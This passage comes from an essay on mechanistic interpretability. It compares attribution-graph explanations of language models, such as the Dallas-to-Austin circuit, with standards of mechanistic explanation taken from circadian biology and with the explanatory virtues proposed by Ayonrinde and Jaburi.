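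Several circuits may fit because the network contains several. Yavuz studied questions that take two steps to answer. One, about *The Lion King*, has Simba as its intermediate step and Scar as its answer. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, the model preferred "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer. Across three small models, the full group changed it in 28 of 32 cases, and in 17 of those 28, two sets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

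A diagram of one such set would be correct about the neurons it showed, but it would mislead readers who took them to be the only ones. Drawing the alternatives, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the shortcut, would avoid this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the existence of alternative sets to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function.

In other cases, researchers can't tell which of two incompatible descriptions is right. Biologists had this problem in 2007 with two models of the cyanobacterial clock. Rust and colleagues resolved it by adding KaiA, because the models predicted different results. Researchers can look for a similar experiment on a neural network, but it would have to be stricter than the field's own causal tests, which the rival explanations found by Méloux and colleagues had already passed.

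Alternatively, as Méloux and colleagues discuss, researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the model. This is reasonable for a single practical task but risky as a general policy, because an explanation can fit all the evidence so far and fail in a new situation, as the gene loop explanation for cyanobacteria did when biologists tested it in the dark. The evidence for the Dallas graph supports a step that represents the state, but it doesn't show that only these particular features could represent it.

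### A rival list of standards

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a different list, which they designed for neural networks. They begin with two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations that contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, they recommend "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and consider three of them the most important for deciding between explanations:

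- Simplicity can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that nobody used to build the explanation.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity.

They also value unification and co-explanation, which concern how well an explanation connects separate observations. Co-explanation has a simple formula for two observations, x₁ and x₂:

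log [P(x₁ and x₂) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂))]

The probabilities are calculated by assuming that the explanation is true. Suppose the answers "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland each have a probability of ½. If the explanation is two separate graphs, the answers are unrelated, so the probability of both is ¼, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If the explanation is a shared schema, one mechanism produces both answers, so they tend to succeed or fail together and the probability of both might be 0.4. The ratio is then 1.6 and the score is about 0.68 bits.

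The table compares the two lists and gives the verdicts on the Dallas graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be "ontic" and "causal-mechanistic", among other things, before they consider its virtues.

| Condition from biology | Does the Dallas graph meet it? | Nearest item on the other list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear phenomenon | Partly: one output, with no stated range | None |
| Marks with known meanings | Within this graph only | None |
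| Shows the inside of the mechanism | Yes, through the "Texas" step | Causal-mechanistic |
| Matches real parts and causal relations | Partly: the features belong to a substitute | Ontic |
| Shows the actual mechanism | Probably, for the main route | Accuracy |
| Connected stages and visible gaps | Partly: the movement between tokens is unmarked | Causal-mechanistic |
| No irrelevant detail | Depends on the contrast, which is unstated | Simplicity |
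| Would produce the phenomenon as drawn | Not without Claude | None |
| Readers can use it | For simple changes | None |
| Applies to a type | No | Unification and co-explanation |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit explanations are generally weak on unification, co-explanation and general laws. Applying the biological list suggests much the same weakness, the lack of a schema. The two assessments are not entirely independent, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Bechtel and Abrahamsen as one source for their causal-mechanistic requirement.

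A diagram can meet the biological conditions and still give an explanation that is too easy to vary. Someone could move the feature for central Texas landmarks from the "say Austin" group to the "Texas" group, and the diagram might fit the experiments equally well. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this freedom by fixing the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions.

General laws are a more doubtful virtue in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved, and contrast law-seeking sciences such as physics with biology, which people often regard as descriptive. But circadian biologists did much more than list parts, and they did it with a schema rather than a law. The schema was delayed negative feedback, which they could fill in differently for flies and mammals. A similar schema might be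 enough for neural networks too.

Neither list makes it easy to check whether the parts would produce the phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a stronger guarantee with a shorter proof. This would provide that check for a network diagram, as Goldbeter's simulation did for the clock, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

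The list of biological conditions can help someone drawing a diagram see what it lacks, such as a stated phenomenon or a mark for a gap. The list of virtues is more helpful for choosing between two finished diagrams.

### Where networks differ from organisms

An article on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, compares AI models to living organisms, describing both as "complex systems whose mechanisms emerge without being intentionally programmed". The comparison is fair in this respect, but some differences between them affect how strictly we should apply standards from biology.

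Researchers can observe a neural network perfectly, so they cannot miss a neuron's activation in the way a biologist can miss a rhythm in a cell. Young and colleagues, for example, found no daily rhythm in the RNA of the *period* gene because their method missed it. Researchers can also repeat any experiment on a network exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

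Interventions are also easier in a neural network. To find out whether PER acts inside the cell, Zeng and colleagues had to produce flies that made too much of it in certain cells of the eye. Lindsey and colleagues could replace Texas with five other places by changing some numbers inside the model. We can therefore hold a network diagram to a higher standard than a biological one, and an important arrow that nobody has tested is harder to excuse. But this ease also lets researchers try many layers and intervention strengths until one works, so they should report how many they tried or fix the settings beforehand.

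The parts of a neural network are less certain than those of a biological mechanism. Once biologists had discovered PER, they could isolate it, and it was the same protein in every experiment. A feature depends on how researchers trained the substitute, and a larger substitute may split it into several. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking this literally, because features, unlike cells, aren't well defined. Neurons are better defined than features, but researchers still dispute whether they are the right parts.

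Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. They measure explanatory faithfulness by comparing activations at each layer. An attribution graph is built from a substitute model that has been corrected to match the original's activations on one prompt. The substitute would automatically pass this test on that prompt, so the test is informative only without the corrections and over many prompts.

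Biologists need to test a diagram on a sample of animals, whereas researchers studying a neural network need a sample of prompts. Individual flies differ, so Konopka and Benzer had to record several of each strain, but a clock diagram that holds for a fly one day will hold the next. Every copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same weights, so one copy is enough, but the active features change with every prompt.

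Results also transfer less easily between networks than between species. Flies and mammals both have PER because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so a finding about the fly's protein is a good starting point for studying the mouse's. Claude and Gemma have no shared list of features, so the experiments on Gemma can't confirm any particular box or arrow in the graph of Claude, though they do support the idea that language models can find the state before the capital.
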